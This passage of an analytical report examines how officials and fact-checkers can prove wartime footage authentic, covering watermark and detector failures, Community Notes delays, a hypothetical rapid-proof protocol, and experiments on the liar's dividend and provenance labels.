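A watermark is good evidence that AI made an image, but the lack of one proves little. On 7 October 2026 Google opened a public checking site, SynthID.com. According to Novak, it recognises only output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. When he uploaded a picture he had made with Grok, the site found no SynthID and displayed a warning that a company outside the scheme might have generated it. He worries that many people will take such a result to mean the picture is real. An official therefore can't use a negative SynthID result to prove that a video is authentic.

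Even a positive result can be wrong, usually because of the software used to check for the watermark. For much of 2026, the public had to check for SynthID through Gemini. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini combines the watermark check with "its own reasoning", so a user can't easily tell which parts of a reply come from the watermark. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph doctored to show the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that when reporters asked Gemini about the picture three times, it answered first that Google's AI had altered it, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI had not made it.

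Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found in July that when a user uploaded several files in a single chat, Gemini gave every file the result for the first one. It reported a real photograph uploaded after an AI picture as watermarked, and an AI video uploaded after a real photograph as not watermarked. Google fixed the fault that month, after Schenk's fact-checking site reported it.

In October, Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Full Fact calls the images "apparently real", which is fair when the main evidence is the word of the person who posted them. An automatic touch-up by a phone app might also explain some of the results. But a politician whose genuine photograph gets this result faces an accusation backed by Google,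 which is much worse than one from a stranger on X.

An opponent can also cause such a result deliberately, with the reversal attack of making a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph.

### How experts use a score, and how to publish one

Forensic experts treat a detector's score as a lead. They ask which part of the picture produced it and whether something ordinary could explain it, as specialists did when some tools reacted to Netanyahu's coffee cup. Young and colleagues think that detectors are valuable to people who know how the tools fail.

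Anyone judging a clip of an official can check a detector's score by running the same detector on undisputed videos from the same office, downloaded from the same platform. If those videos also score above 90 percent, the detector is probably reacting to the office's camera or the platform's compression, and the disputed clip's score doesn't show whether the clip is AI-generated.

Fact-checkers reasonably publish detector scores alongside other evidence. In Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) on a video of an aeroplane spinning across a runway, the commercial detector Hive gave a score of 73.1 percent. Lead Stories also reported that the clip had appeared on TikTok with an AI label, and that workers whom the plane seemed to run over got up unharmed. A day later, it published a Hive score of 99.9 percent for a video supposedly showing the eye of a hurricane, and traced the clip to an Instagram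 account that labels itself AI-generated. In both cases, the labels would have been enough to identify the clip as AI-generated without Hive.

But the usual wording, that a video is "73.1% likely" to be AI, is a problem because it treats the score as a probability. The score is a probability only if someone has checked that about 73 percent of similar clips with that score are fake. That share depends on the mix of clips, as the 10,000-clip example shows.

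A fact-checker who publishes a score should name the tool, its version and the date, and identify the copy of the file that was tested, ideally with a hash. The article should also give the tool's false-positive rate on comparable footage, or say that the rate is unknown, and include the results from any other tools the fact-checker ran. The mixed results that PolitiFact reported on the Netanyahu videos would have been more informative if readers had known how many tools were run and how many flagged the videos.

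Young and colleagues want companies to offer detectors only to trusted partners, limit the number of queries and return "fake" or "real" without a score, because an attacker who can see the score after each small change learns how to lower it. These limits are sensible for a service that anybody can query thousands of times, though they leave people like Saeed Ismail, whom strangers mistook for an AI creation, without a tool of their own. But they don't justify fact-checkers hiding the scores they have, because publishing one score for a finished case gives an attacker almost no help.

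## Which methods answer fast enough in a war

How quickly footage must be verified depends on what people must decide and how long they can wait. A newsroom's confirmation of a video weeks after an attack can still help a court or a historian, but it comes too late for someone who had to decide that night whether to leave home.

### Warnings nobody could check

During the war of June 2025, many people in Tehran could not tell Israel's real evacuation warnings from spoofed ones circulating at the same time. Alimardani and Rigot report that the real warnings asked millions of people to leave with little or no time to do so, and that some described the area wrongly. Many residents distrusted them by default because they trusted neither government.

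*Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) describes a man who stayed in Sattar Khan, a Tehran neighbourhood. By 18 June much of the country was almost entirely offline, and people had little besides state news, which urged them not to evacuate. When some connections returned on 21 June, he wrote to WITNESS that "Israel has nothing to do with us". Days earlier an Israeli strike in the same neighbourhood had killed a 23-year-old poet, Parnia Abbasi, and her family. Nobody seems to have counted the people who stayed, or died, because they disbelieved a real warning.

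Israelis faced the opposite danger. Ynet's *Fake missiles, phantom pilots and spoofed alerts* reports that tens of thousands of them received a text message titled "OrefAlert" telling them to stay out of bomb shelters. Doubting every message would have protected them from that one, but the same habit could get people killed in Tehran.

Most of these warnings were text, which is easier to authenticate than video. A phone that already held the sender's public key could check a signed warning without internet access. Neighbours could pass the warning from phone to phone with apps such as Briar, which Alimardani and Rigot recommend for getting evidence out during shutdowns. The signature would show that the Israeli military had sent the warning, but not that the streets listed in it were correct.

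### How long each decision can wait

People who need to flee often have no time to verify a warning first. A ballistic missile from Iran reaches Israel in about twelve minutes, so someone who stops to check an alert may not reach a shelter in time.

A fake surrender order leaves a little more time to respond. When a deepfake showed Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, he answered it the same day. Soldiers can also check an order with their commanders, so a fake is more dangerous to a unit that has lost contact with them.

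A government deciding whether to retaliate has radar, satellites and its own people at the scene, so it needs social media clips less. The public lacks these sources, and its beliefs affect how long a war can go on. Iran, for example, claimed to have shot down Israeli F-35 fighters. In an account published by EDMO, fact-checkers at Factnameh found that pictures of the wreckage were AI-generated. State television retracted the claim only on 10 July, more than two weeks after the fighting ended, so it could mislead people about Iran's air defences throughout the war.

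Succession usually takes longest to settle. After a leader's death, ministers and officers need to know whose orders to follow, but this can remain unclear for days or weeks. In Gabon, the soldiers who doubted Ali Bongo's fitness attempted a coup a week after his New Year address. Proof that takes a day may therefore still prevent a coup, although it would come too late to help a family under bombardment.

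### How fast corrections arrive

AFP had published more than 500 debunks in several languages by 1 April 2026, or about 15 a day since the war began, a rate that Chopra calls unprecedented for such a crisis. The total doesn't show how quickly AFP published each one.

The AI video of the Burj Khalifa collapsing had 10 million views and no Community Note twenty hours after an account posted it on X. A note appeared a few hours later, after the video had passed 12 million views. People in Dubai had good reason to take such clips seriously. EBU Spotlight reports that a strike had hit a terminal at Dubai airport, and that genuine videos of smoke near the skyscraper circulated alongside an AI clip of a rocket hitting the building.

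Several recent publications measure how long corrections take. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, analysed 423,915 notes for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation. *Better with Experience* (2026) covers notes on health posts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, published *The trust consensus paradox*. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, proposes a rule for publishing notes faster and collects earlier measurements.

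| Interval | Delay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a note to a verdict on it | Median 6.0 hours for AI-written notes, 6.3 for human ones | Purnell |
| Health post to first proposed note | Median 6.1 to 7.1 hours | *Better with Experience* |
| Note on a health post to a verdict | Median 6.4 to 7.3 hours | *Better with Experience* |
| Misleading post to visible note | Median over 15 hours | ISD |
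| Post to visible note | Average 26 hours | Laprevotte |
| False claim about the 2024 US hurricanes to visible note | Average 46 hours | ISD |
| Start of a false story to a professional fact-check, 2022 US midterm elections | Median four days | Laprevotte |

A few extremely slow notes probably help push the averages above the medians. Either way, a typical note arrives half a day to a day after the post. Laprevotte cites studies that found roughly 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened by then.

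X shows a note only if raters who normally disagree with each other both find it helpful, and about 9 percent of notes pass. Purnell found that 7.1 percent of human-written notes on war and conflict passed, compared with 13.2 percent of AI-written ones. In *X and Trump admin decide fact-checking is good, actually*, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) looked at notes on AI-generated pictures and videos from the first days of the Iran war. Eleven posts with a visible note had more than 36 million views, while the posts that 38 undisplayed notes were about had 47 million.

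X has let AI programs write Community Notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86 percent. But the AI programs pick posts from lists that depend mostly on users asking for a check. In June 2026 the median post was about three hours old when it reached the broadest list and ten hours old when it reached the narrowest. One post in ten reached the broadest list within nine minutes, so a conspicuous fake may get a draft note quickly.

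People still have to rate the draft, and a note effectively needs ten ratings. X then holds an approved note for 30 to 60 minutes before showing it, and new ratings take about 20 minutes to reach the scoring software. Laprevotte estimates that these two delays total about 65 minutes, so even with instant ratings, a note would hardly ever appear in the first hour. Laprevotte's own rule would publish notes a median of 0.9 hours sooner, but they still wouldn't appear within minutes.

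A platform can't order volunteers to turn up in a crisis the way a newsroom can move its staff. Brookings, an American think tank, makes this point about the Iran war, when users wrote more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI in the first weeks. Volunteers can also be wrong, as they were about Netanyahu's ring.

Professionals verify footage best very early on. Eurovision News Spotlight's *On the digital frontlines of the Iran-Israel war* describes a "golden window" of about 30 minutes for finding and verifying eyewitness footage before old videos swamp it, and warns that the window is shrinking. Factnameh noticed something similar on 13 June 2025, when its staff expected recycled pictures of the first explosions in Tehran but found real ones, which some people were already calling fake.

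Fakes can also appear within that window. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* reports that the probably AI-generated clip of the strike on Evin prison was on X within minutes of the attack. The BBC and Sky News were among the outlets that shared it, according to Alimardani and Gregory.

Experts sometimes still disagree weeks after a video appears. On 15 June 2025 Iranian state media released a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. The strike was real, but some of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's tools found evidence of AI in the video, while BBC Verify and Hany Farid found no conclusive sign of fakery. Alimardani and Gregory still described the case as unresolved on 28 July, six weeks later.

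### The four methods side by side

The table compares how quickly each method can produce an answer. The times for witnesses and detection come mainly from the Netanyahu and Borhan Street cases. The times for live proof are estimates, because no government seems to have tried the beacon protocol in a crisis.

| Method | What must be ready | First answer | Reliable answer | Without internet access | How an enemy could block it |
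|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing at the camera | A signing camera, a trusted certificate, an original file that people can reach | Seconds after publication | Seconds, or weeks if someone finds a flaw in the camera | The camera can still sign, but timestamps and checks for revoked certificates must wait | Strip the record from copies, or overload the servers behind timestamps and validation |
| Live proof | Beacons, archives and a controlled lamp, or reporters on call | Minutes | Within an hour for specialists, about a day for an open press conference | Possible by radio, if someone has set it up | Jam the link, overload the beacons or archives, threaten the venue |
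| Independent witnesses | Reporters near the scene, contacts, file pictures | Minutes if a reporter is present, otherwise hours | The same day to five days | Yes, if the witness can reach a broadcaster | Cut networks, bar or impersonate reporters, bury them in fakes |
| Detection tools | A tool with known error rates on similar footage | Seconds | Days, sometimes never | Only with software on a local computer | Compress or alter the clip, flood an online service with queries |

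An enemy can overload an online service by sending it so many requests that genuine ones don't get through. Signing is only partly exposed to this, because the viewer's own device can check the signature. The vulnerable parts are the servers that issue timestamps, list revoked certificates or, in Apple's case, turn the camera's data into a viewable picture.

If the checking software can't reach the list of revoked certificates, it must either accept or reject the signature. If it accepts, an enemy with a stolen certificate can attack the server that hosts the list and pass off a fake while it is down. If it rejects, the same attack makes real footage fail the check. Web browsers face the same problem, and one solution is to attach a recent signed confirmation that the certificate is still good, so the software doesn't have to contact the server. A press office could also put copies of its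 originals on servers in several countries.

An enemy can also overload human experts. WITNESS's force had about 40 experts in 2024, and someone posing as a small newsroom could send it dozens of plausible clips on the morning of an attack. There is no published case of this. Community Notes can be obstructed by their own raters. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes of their choice. In Laprevotte's own tests of X's present system, a single established account suppressed 24.4 percent of the notes it targeted.

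### A leader nobody has seen

Mojtaba Khamenei became Iran's supreme leader on 8 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes killed his father. The Week's *Security threats or severe injuries?* (2026) reports that he missed his father's funeral in July, officially because of security risks, and that he had communicated only in writing since taking office. Officials played down reports of severe burns and leg wounds, and many Iranians wondered whether he could govern.

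On 8 August, Iran's semi-official Mehr agency released a video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei talking to several people. Mehr did not say when or where it was filmed, or who the others were, according to Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei* reports that the video ran for less than 15 seconds.

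By the next day people had recognised the video of Mojtaba Khamenei as old footage from the city of Qom, apparently of a religious class, the Israeli site Israelinfo reported in *«Первое видео» с Моджтабой Хаменеи оказалось старыми кадрами из Кума*. An Iranian source told the Russian agency TASS that the recording predated Khamenei's appointment, and that he was well and staying hidden for security. The Moscow radio station Говорит Москва carried the remark in *В Иране назвали опубликованное видео с Моджабой Хаменеи старым*.

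Iran had an obvious reason to hide the location, but hiding the date protected nobody. Iran could have proved the date of a recent recording without revealing where it was made.

### The first ten minutes

The following scenario is an illustration, and its clock times are guesses about what a well-rehearsed office could manage. Charles Bennett designed the beacon protocol, and several of the other steps have precedents in Kyiv and Jerusalem.

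At 14:00 a missile hits the government quarter of a capital. The prime minister is in a bunker elsewhere in the city. Her staff have a signing camera, a blank wall, a lamp that public beacons control, and software that sends hashes to archives abroad.

- 14:02: A post on X announces that she is dead.
- 14:03: Her security chief and press secretary decide whether to answer. If she appears, the enemy learns that the missile missed her.
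- 14:04: The office publishes a written denial. It is quick but weak evidence.
- 14:05: An aide starts the camera. The lamp throws the beacons' pattern over her face and the wall while she talks about the strike. Every ten seconds the software sends off a hash.
- 14:06: The recording ends.
- 14:07: The aide plays it back and listens for sirens or aircraft that would help someone work out the district. If there are any, she has to record again, because cutting them out would change the hashes.
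- 14:10: The office puts the signed original on its website and sends a copy to the national broadcaster.

The manifest and the upload's network address can also reveal the location. The aide has to switch off the manifest's location field, and the upload should go by cable to an office elsewhere so that its network address points there.

By 14:10 the office has evidence that it could not create later. If the security chief prefers not to release the video yet, the office can still send the hashes at once and hold the video until evening.

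Few people can use this evidence yet. Most viewers will see only another video from the prime minister's office, and people without internet access will hear only a voice on the radio. Even specialists can't yet rule out that the light pattern was faked in real time. Someone will run the clip through a detector by 14:11, but the result from a compressed copy will mean very little.

### The first hour

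Newsrooms that installed the checking software beforehand can confirm the signature, the hashes and the pattern of light by about 14:20, while the others will probably spend the hour learning how it works.

At 14:25, with the lamp still running, the prime minister joins a video call with the leader of the opposition and reporters from three rival agencies, who all record it. Live fakes can answer unscripted questions, so the call alone proves little. The opposition leader, who has little reason to vouch for an impostor, can get stronger evidence by asking about a private conversation the two had with no aide present.

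By 14:45 the agencies can report what they saw and how they checked it. Their report would be much stronger if one of their reporters had been in the bunker from the start, without a phone and having agreed to keep the place secret. Bringing a reporter there after the strike would take longer and might reveal its location to the enemy.

A Community Note on the 14:02 post could not appear before about 15:10, even if a volunteer wrote it at 14:05 and ten raters approved it immediately. At the median delay ISD reported, it would appear after 05:00 the next morning.

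The office also has to repeat the recording, because the one from 14:05 doesn't show that she survived a second missile at 14:40. Each new recording takes a few minutes and carries the same small risk of revealing something.

### The first day

In the evening the prime minister can meet reporters in person, as Zelensky did in Kyiv, somewhere other than the bunker. The reporters leave their phones behind, film with their own cameras and hold the footage until she has left. Their agencies publish hashes of the footage as it is filmed, so the delay gives a forger no extra time.

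Real offices have been about as fast as this or slower. Netanyahu met the foreign press ten days after the main rumour started. Lead Stories' *Russia Did NOT Confirm Vladimir Putin Is Dead* (2026) describes a claim that Putin was dead as of 25 November 2026. Putin appeared in public the next day, and the fact-check came out on 27 November.

Forensic laboratories can start on the 14:10 video that afternoon, but they may need days. If they took as long as the teams that examined the café video for BOOM, they would report five days after the strike, long after the cabinet and the army had settled whose orders to follow.

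## Whether proof changes minds

Suppose the prime minister's staff do everything right and publish the evidence ten minutes after the missile hits. Whether it changes anyone's mind depends on why people doubted her, and researchers disagree about that. Some think people who call real footage fake are mostly protecting a belief, so better proof achieves little. Others think most viewers are unsure and will follow good evidence when they see it.

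### Protecting a belief, or unsure what to believe

Some of the best evidence of motivated disbelief comes from Sudan, where war broke out in April 2023 between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The army's supporters spread the claim that the paramilitary leader, known as Hemedti, was dead. When videos of him kept appearing, people explained them as AI, a twin or a humanoid robot. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* reports a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports, in which 33.1 percent of 557 people said the news of his death had made them happy. Of 378 people who had later seen a video of him, only 52.6 percent believed it was real.

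Sudanese commenters also judged a fake by its politics. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-generated recording in which the army's chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers into civilians' homes. Of the 106 most-liked comments, 82.1 percent expressed distrust of the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons people gave concerned AI. More than a third were attacks on the source, and about a sixth came from people who took the recording as genuine and objected only to the presenter's account of it. People who reject a fake out of loyalty can misjudge other footage for the same reason, and a digital signature would do little to persuade them.

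People who doubt real footage may simply be unsure, because they have little to go on. Ramos found that people spot AI content about as well as chance, so they have to rely on whatever clues they can find. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that viewers judged the message of a real recording sharply less credible when the video was visually distorted, even though its content was unchanged. Loyalty to a side is unlikely to explain that drop, since the content was the same. Each condition used only one video, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

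Sudanese commenters also rejected a false claim that a recording was AI-generated. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and two others was a deepfake. It was authentic, and 91.4 percent of 105 comments on his statement expressed distrust of him. The most common reason given was that the AI of the time could not have produced the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. However, many commenters also disliked Ardol, which gave them another reason to disbelieve him.

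Asking people whether a video is real does not show whether doubters dismissed the proof or weighed it fairly but started with strong doubts. Suppose a piece of proof is 20 times as likely to turn up if the video is real as if it is fake. A viewer who gave the video an even chance of being real should now be 95 percent sure it is. A viewer who gave it a 1 percent chance should move to about 17 percent, and will still answer "fake". A pollster would take the second viewer for closed-minded, although both weighed the proof in the same way. Beam Reports' figures have this problem too, because the 47.4 percent who did not believe the Hemedti videos include people who were only uncertain.

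To detect motivated disbelief, researchers would need to compare people who start with the same belief about a video and see the same proof that it is real, but differ in whether they want it to be real. If those who want it to be fake change their minds less, they are protecting a belief. No published experiment seems to test exactly this, though several come close.

### When a politician cries deepfake

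In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran the first experiments on whether lying about evidence benefits the liar. They surveyed 15,287 American adults in five studies between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant either read about a real scandal or watched a clip of it lasting about ten seconds. In each scandal, one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing.

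The politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The researchers had written the replies themselves, and told participants so at the end.

The table shows the gain in support, compared with silence, in the two studies that used both text and video. Gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

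| Study and false claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021, stressing uncertainty | 0.19 | No reliable gain |
| February 2021, blaming opponents | 0.15 | No reliable gain |
| November 2022, stressing uncertainty | 0.24 | No reliable gain |
| November 2022, blaming opponents | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The lie worked against written reports, cutting the share of people who opposed the politician from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent in February 2021. It mostly failed against video, which should reassure anyone who films an official doing wrong.

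The only gain against video came in the later study, and Schiff and colleagues could not establish why. By then only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent, but the study also ran just after an election and recruited people through a different company. The difference between text and video may also be partly due to the wording. A politician responding to a written report only had to call the story false, while one responding to a video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is harder to believe.

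Falsely blaming opponents raised a politician's support by 0.28 standard deviations among their own party's voters and by 0.17 among the other party's. The rise among the other party's voters favours the view that people are unsure, because if they only defended their own side, the lie should have had no effect on those voters, or even backfired. Loyalty probably explains some of the gap between the two figures.

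Schiff and colleagues also tested a correction in a 2021 study. Some participants read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim, and the politician's gain disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that proof can undo the liar's dividend, but the politician had gained only 0.08 standard deviations from the lie, which was barely distinguishable from zero, and the scandal was presented in text rather than video.

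All of this data predates the video generators most people now know. The closest newer test is in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), which used data gathered in early 2024. Its 182 participants in Germany, mostly students, watched authentic footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. The researchers asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. The participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

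The two politicians scored higher on leadership ability when they lied (4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale) than when they apologised (2.97 and 3.01), a difference of about one standard deviation. The lie also made people doubt the footage. On a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), where 4 meant undecided, the average rating rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for one video and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other.

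These results do not overturn the earlier ones, because they come from a different comparison. An apology confirms that the video is real and admits to being drunk at work, so part of the gap comes from the confession. Schiff and colleagues compared lying about a video with saying nothing. When they compared a lie with an apology, using text, the lie did better by only 0.10 standard deviations. Grohmann and colleagues point out that viewers found about half of the earlier videos somewhat familiar, which may have made them harder to deny.

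Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with silence using video since much better generators appeared in 2025 and 2026. The dividend against video has probably grown, since people have less reason to think that video is hard to fake, but that is a guess. The figures most often quoted to reassure people about video are at least four years old.

### How viewers read a provenance label

Signing helps the public only if people understand what a provenance label means. Young and colleagues left the question of whether they do to later research, and experiments so far have had mixed results.

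In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in October and November 2024. Each preview had a headline, an introduction and a photograph from an outlet such as the BBC or The Sun. Some previews had nothing underneath, while others had a Content Credentials logo, a few details about the source, or a full panel with a verification statement and the picture's edit history. People who saw provenance information found the pictures more credible and trusted the outlets more.

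The study shows that labels raise trust, but it doesn't show that they help people tell real pictures from fake ones, because none of the pictures was AI-generated. Most of the articles were about subjects like finance, where few readers have a motive to doubt a photograph. The researchers also made up some of the label details when the real ones weren't public, and used the same placeholder text for the edits. Participants had no way to check any of it, so a convincing imitation of a label might have raised their trust just as much.

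In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), 595 British and American participants rated posts, some with deceptive pictures, in an imitation Twitter feed. They then rated the same posts again with provenance information attached. This information often lowered trust in deceptive media, especially pictures combined from several sources.

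But incomplete or invalid credentials also lowered trust, and in some cases led people to disbelieve honest media. Participants seem to have treated a problem with the credentials as a problem with the media itself. The finding is more believable because it ran against the interests of Adobe and the BBC, which both back C2PA and had staff on Feng's team.

Provenance records would often break in a war, because platforms strip manifests from files and a manufacturer can revoke its cameras' certificates overnight, as Nikon did. If viewers react as Feng and colleagues' participants did, an official whose valid signature later breaks may be worse off than one who never signed.

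*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that a label may encourage people to mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true.

### What AI labels and warnings do to real pictures

The opposite approach, labelling fakes, does reduce belief in them. In two experiments in October and December 2023, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-generated images that had circulated, with or without a label. On average, labels lowered belief in the images' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in October and 0.25 in December. In the October experiment, a label saying the content was "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14, compared with 0.27 for one saying it was "manipulated". Participants saw no authentic pictures, so the study can't show how labels affect belief in real ones.

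For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts in April 2025. Six contained real news photographs and six contained AI-generated pictures, three of which were labelled for some participants. The labels reduced belief that the events in those three pictures had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also slightly increased belief in the pictures without labels, by about a fifth as much.

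That spillover should help authentic footage, but it also helps unlabelled fakes. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which platforms had labelled only 33 percent of the deepfakes that experts identified.

AI labels also affect what people believe about the event itself. *AI labels in practice*, a summary from HGI, a security research institute in Bochum, describes a study in which people relied heavily on the labels. They often judged true information to be false when an AI-generated picture accompanied it, and put more trust in real photographs used out of context. Koltermann's *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (2026) reported on the same study while the EU was preparing to require such labels.

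Both errors matter in a war. An accurate label on the AI picture of the Minab backpack could have led some people to doubt the strike on the school. The Gaza aid-site clip was authentic, so it would have carried no AI label, and that might have made the foundation's account of it more convincing.

General warnings are even cruder, because they do not point to any particular picture. Grohmann and colleagues cite 2023 research in which warnings about misinformation lowered the credibility of news in general. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* raises the same concern about games that teach people to recognise manipulation, which may make players more suspicious of everything instead of better at spotting what is false. Chesney and Citron predicted this problem in 2018.

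This suspicion may already be hurting honest news organisations. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. On average, the picture made little difference to whether people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But many thought even the real photograph was AI-generated. Demand for the newsletter and the outlet's perceived quality were both about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the picture was AI, even when it was real.

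Labels did little to correct these mistakes. Adena and colleagues randomised the picture and the label but not participants' beliefs, so part of the 10 points may come from people who already disliked the outlet and suspected its photographs for that reason.

A single lie from a politician did not have such a wide effect. Schiff and colleagues did not find that a false claim lowered trust in the media compared with silence, though in one of their studies trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the lie than after an apology. Grohmann and colleagues did not find that a false claim lowered trust compared with an apology. Participants who thought the German study's videos were fake trusted the media less, but they may have distrusted it already.

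### Believing the footage, believing the official, acting on it

Proof can change whether people believe a recording without changing what they think of the official in it, or what they do next.

In the German experiment, only about a sixth of the lie's benefit to the politician came from doubt about the video. The rest may have come from something else, perhaps that a politician who fights back looks stronger than one who apologises. In several studies by Schiff and colleagues, support for the politician also rose although belief in the scandal did not measurably fall. But when they asked more precisely, in November 2022, whether the politician "really said" the words, 44 percent of people who had seen no denial believed it, against 35 or 36 percent of those who had seen one. If some supporters know that the footage is real and don't care, proving it real will not reduce their support.

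Corrections of fakes face the same difficulty. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a week-long experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. Some watched a manipulated video in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. Fact-checks reduced belief in the fake but did not repair people's feelings about the politician it showed.

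Dan (2025) reports more encouraging evidence in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician's standing and made people less likely to say they would vote for the politician, but fact-checks reduced the damage. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler argue in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers who measure only whether people find a video credible miss such changes in attitude.

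Labels change what people do even less than what they believe. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, labels reduced people's stated willingness to share a post by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, while reducing belief by 0.21 and 0.25, and had no clear effect on commenting. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Most believed a label saying that AI had written a message about public policy, but the message persuaded them just as much as one labelled as the work of a human expert.

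How much this matters depends on what the footage is for. Netanyahu's café video only had to convince people that he was alive, whatever they thought of him. But an evacuation warning fails if people accept it as authentic but distrust the sender and stay at home. The right response to a fake surrender order is to do nothing, so a correction may be good enough even if it only leaves soldiers uncertain.

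### What the experiments leave out about war

Nearly all the participants sat safely at a screen in the United States, Britain, Norway, Germany or the Netherlands. In the tests of false deepfake claims, they judged politicians who had left office or who were unfamiliar to them. Schiff and colleagues chose former politicians to avoid affecting real votes. They acknowledge that current leaders might gain more from such claims, or that opinions about them might be harder to change.

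In the experiments, most participants saw one false claim, once, and answered within minutes. Nobody replied to the fact-check with a new clue, as doubters did when they moved from Netanyahu's cup to his ring and then his sleeves. People who accept one piece of proof may drift back to doubt after a week of such posts, which a ten-minute survey would miss. Fear may also make proof more or less persuasive, though someone deciding whether to leave home has a far stronger reason to get the answer right.

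LeeYouk's study is the closest to a current war, but it had only fifteen participants, all American residents. They looked at posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, some with authentic pictures and others with AI-generated or AI-edited ones. In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with how a post disclosed its use of AI but did not trust the picture. The viewers rated an authentic picture 4.27 out of 5 for credibility and a fully AI-generated one 1.53, though the pictures also differed in what they showed. One viewer asked what would happen if the detector mistook real content for AI.

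The Sudanese evidence comes from people living through a war or with family in one. But the most-liked comments show what the most vocal people think, and nobody randomly assigned commenters to see better proof.

### A study that would settle it

A better experiment would recruit people before any dispute begins, in a country at war or close to it, and ask them regularly what they hope is true. When somebody claims that a real video of an official is fake, the researchers would first ask each participant how likely it is that the video is real, from 0 to 100. They would then randomly assign each participant to receive one kind of proof (a valid signature, the word of foreign reporters who were in the room, confirmation from the official's opponents, or a detector's score) or nothing until the next day.

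The researchers would ask for the probability again immediately, a day later and a month later. They would also record whether people trusted the official and what people did, such as sharing the clip or signing up for the official's emergency alerts. Some of the videos would have to be fakes, so the researchers could tell whether people had become better judges or just trusted everything more. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* proposes going further by following one file from its creation to a contested decision, then introducing a missing record, a revoked key or valid evidence against it, to see whether people's decisions change as they should.

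If people are mostly unsure whether a video is real, strong proof should change their minds more than weak proof. Those who initially think it equally likely to be real should also shift by similar amounts, whatever they hope is true. If people are protecting a belief, those who want the video to be fake should barely shift, however good the proof is.

The study would have to be large. Suppose half the participants want the footage to be fake, and the researchers compare one kind of proof with none. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in how far the proof moves each half, at the usual threshold for significance, they would need about 12,500 people. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 3,100. Grohmann and colleagues had 182 participants, enough to detect only a simple effect of at least 0.42 standard deviations.

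The ethical problems are manageable if researchers randomise who sees the proof rather than who hears the accusation. Nobody would hear a new lie about a live emergency, and people who weren't shown the proof on the first day would see it on the second. That delay would still be unacceptable for evacuation warnings, so a study of those would have to use old ones. A news agency could run a simpler version with its own readers by randomly varying which evidence appears at the top of a fact-check.

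## What happens to footage that nobody could sign

When viewers see signed and unsigned footage side by side, the signatures may make the unsigned clips less believable. Many of those clips come from people who could not have signed them, such as bystanders with old phones or protesters under an internet blackout. Supporters of provenance think they can manage this side effect, but human rights groups fear it will give deniers a new excuse to dismiss real footage.

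### Why a missing signature becomes a clue

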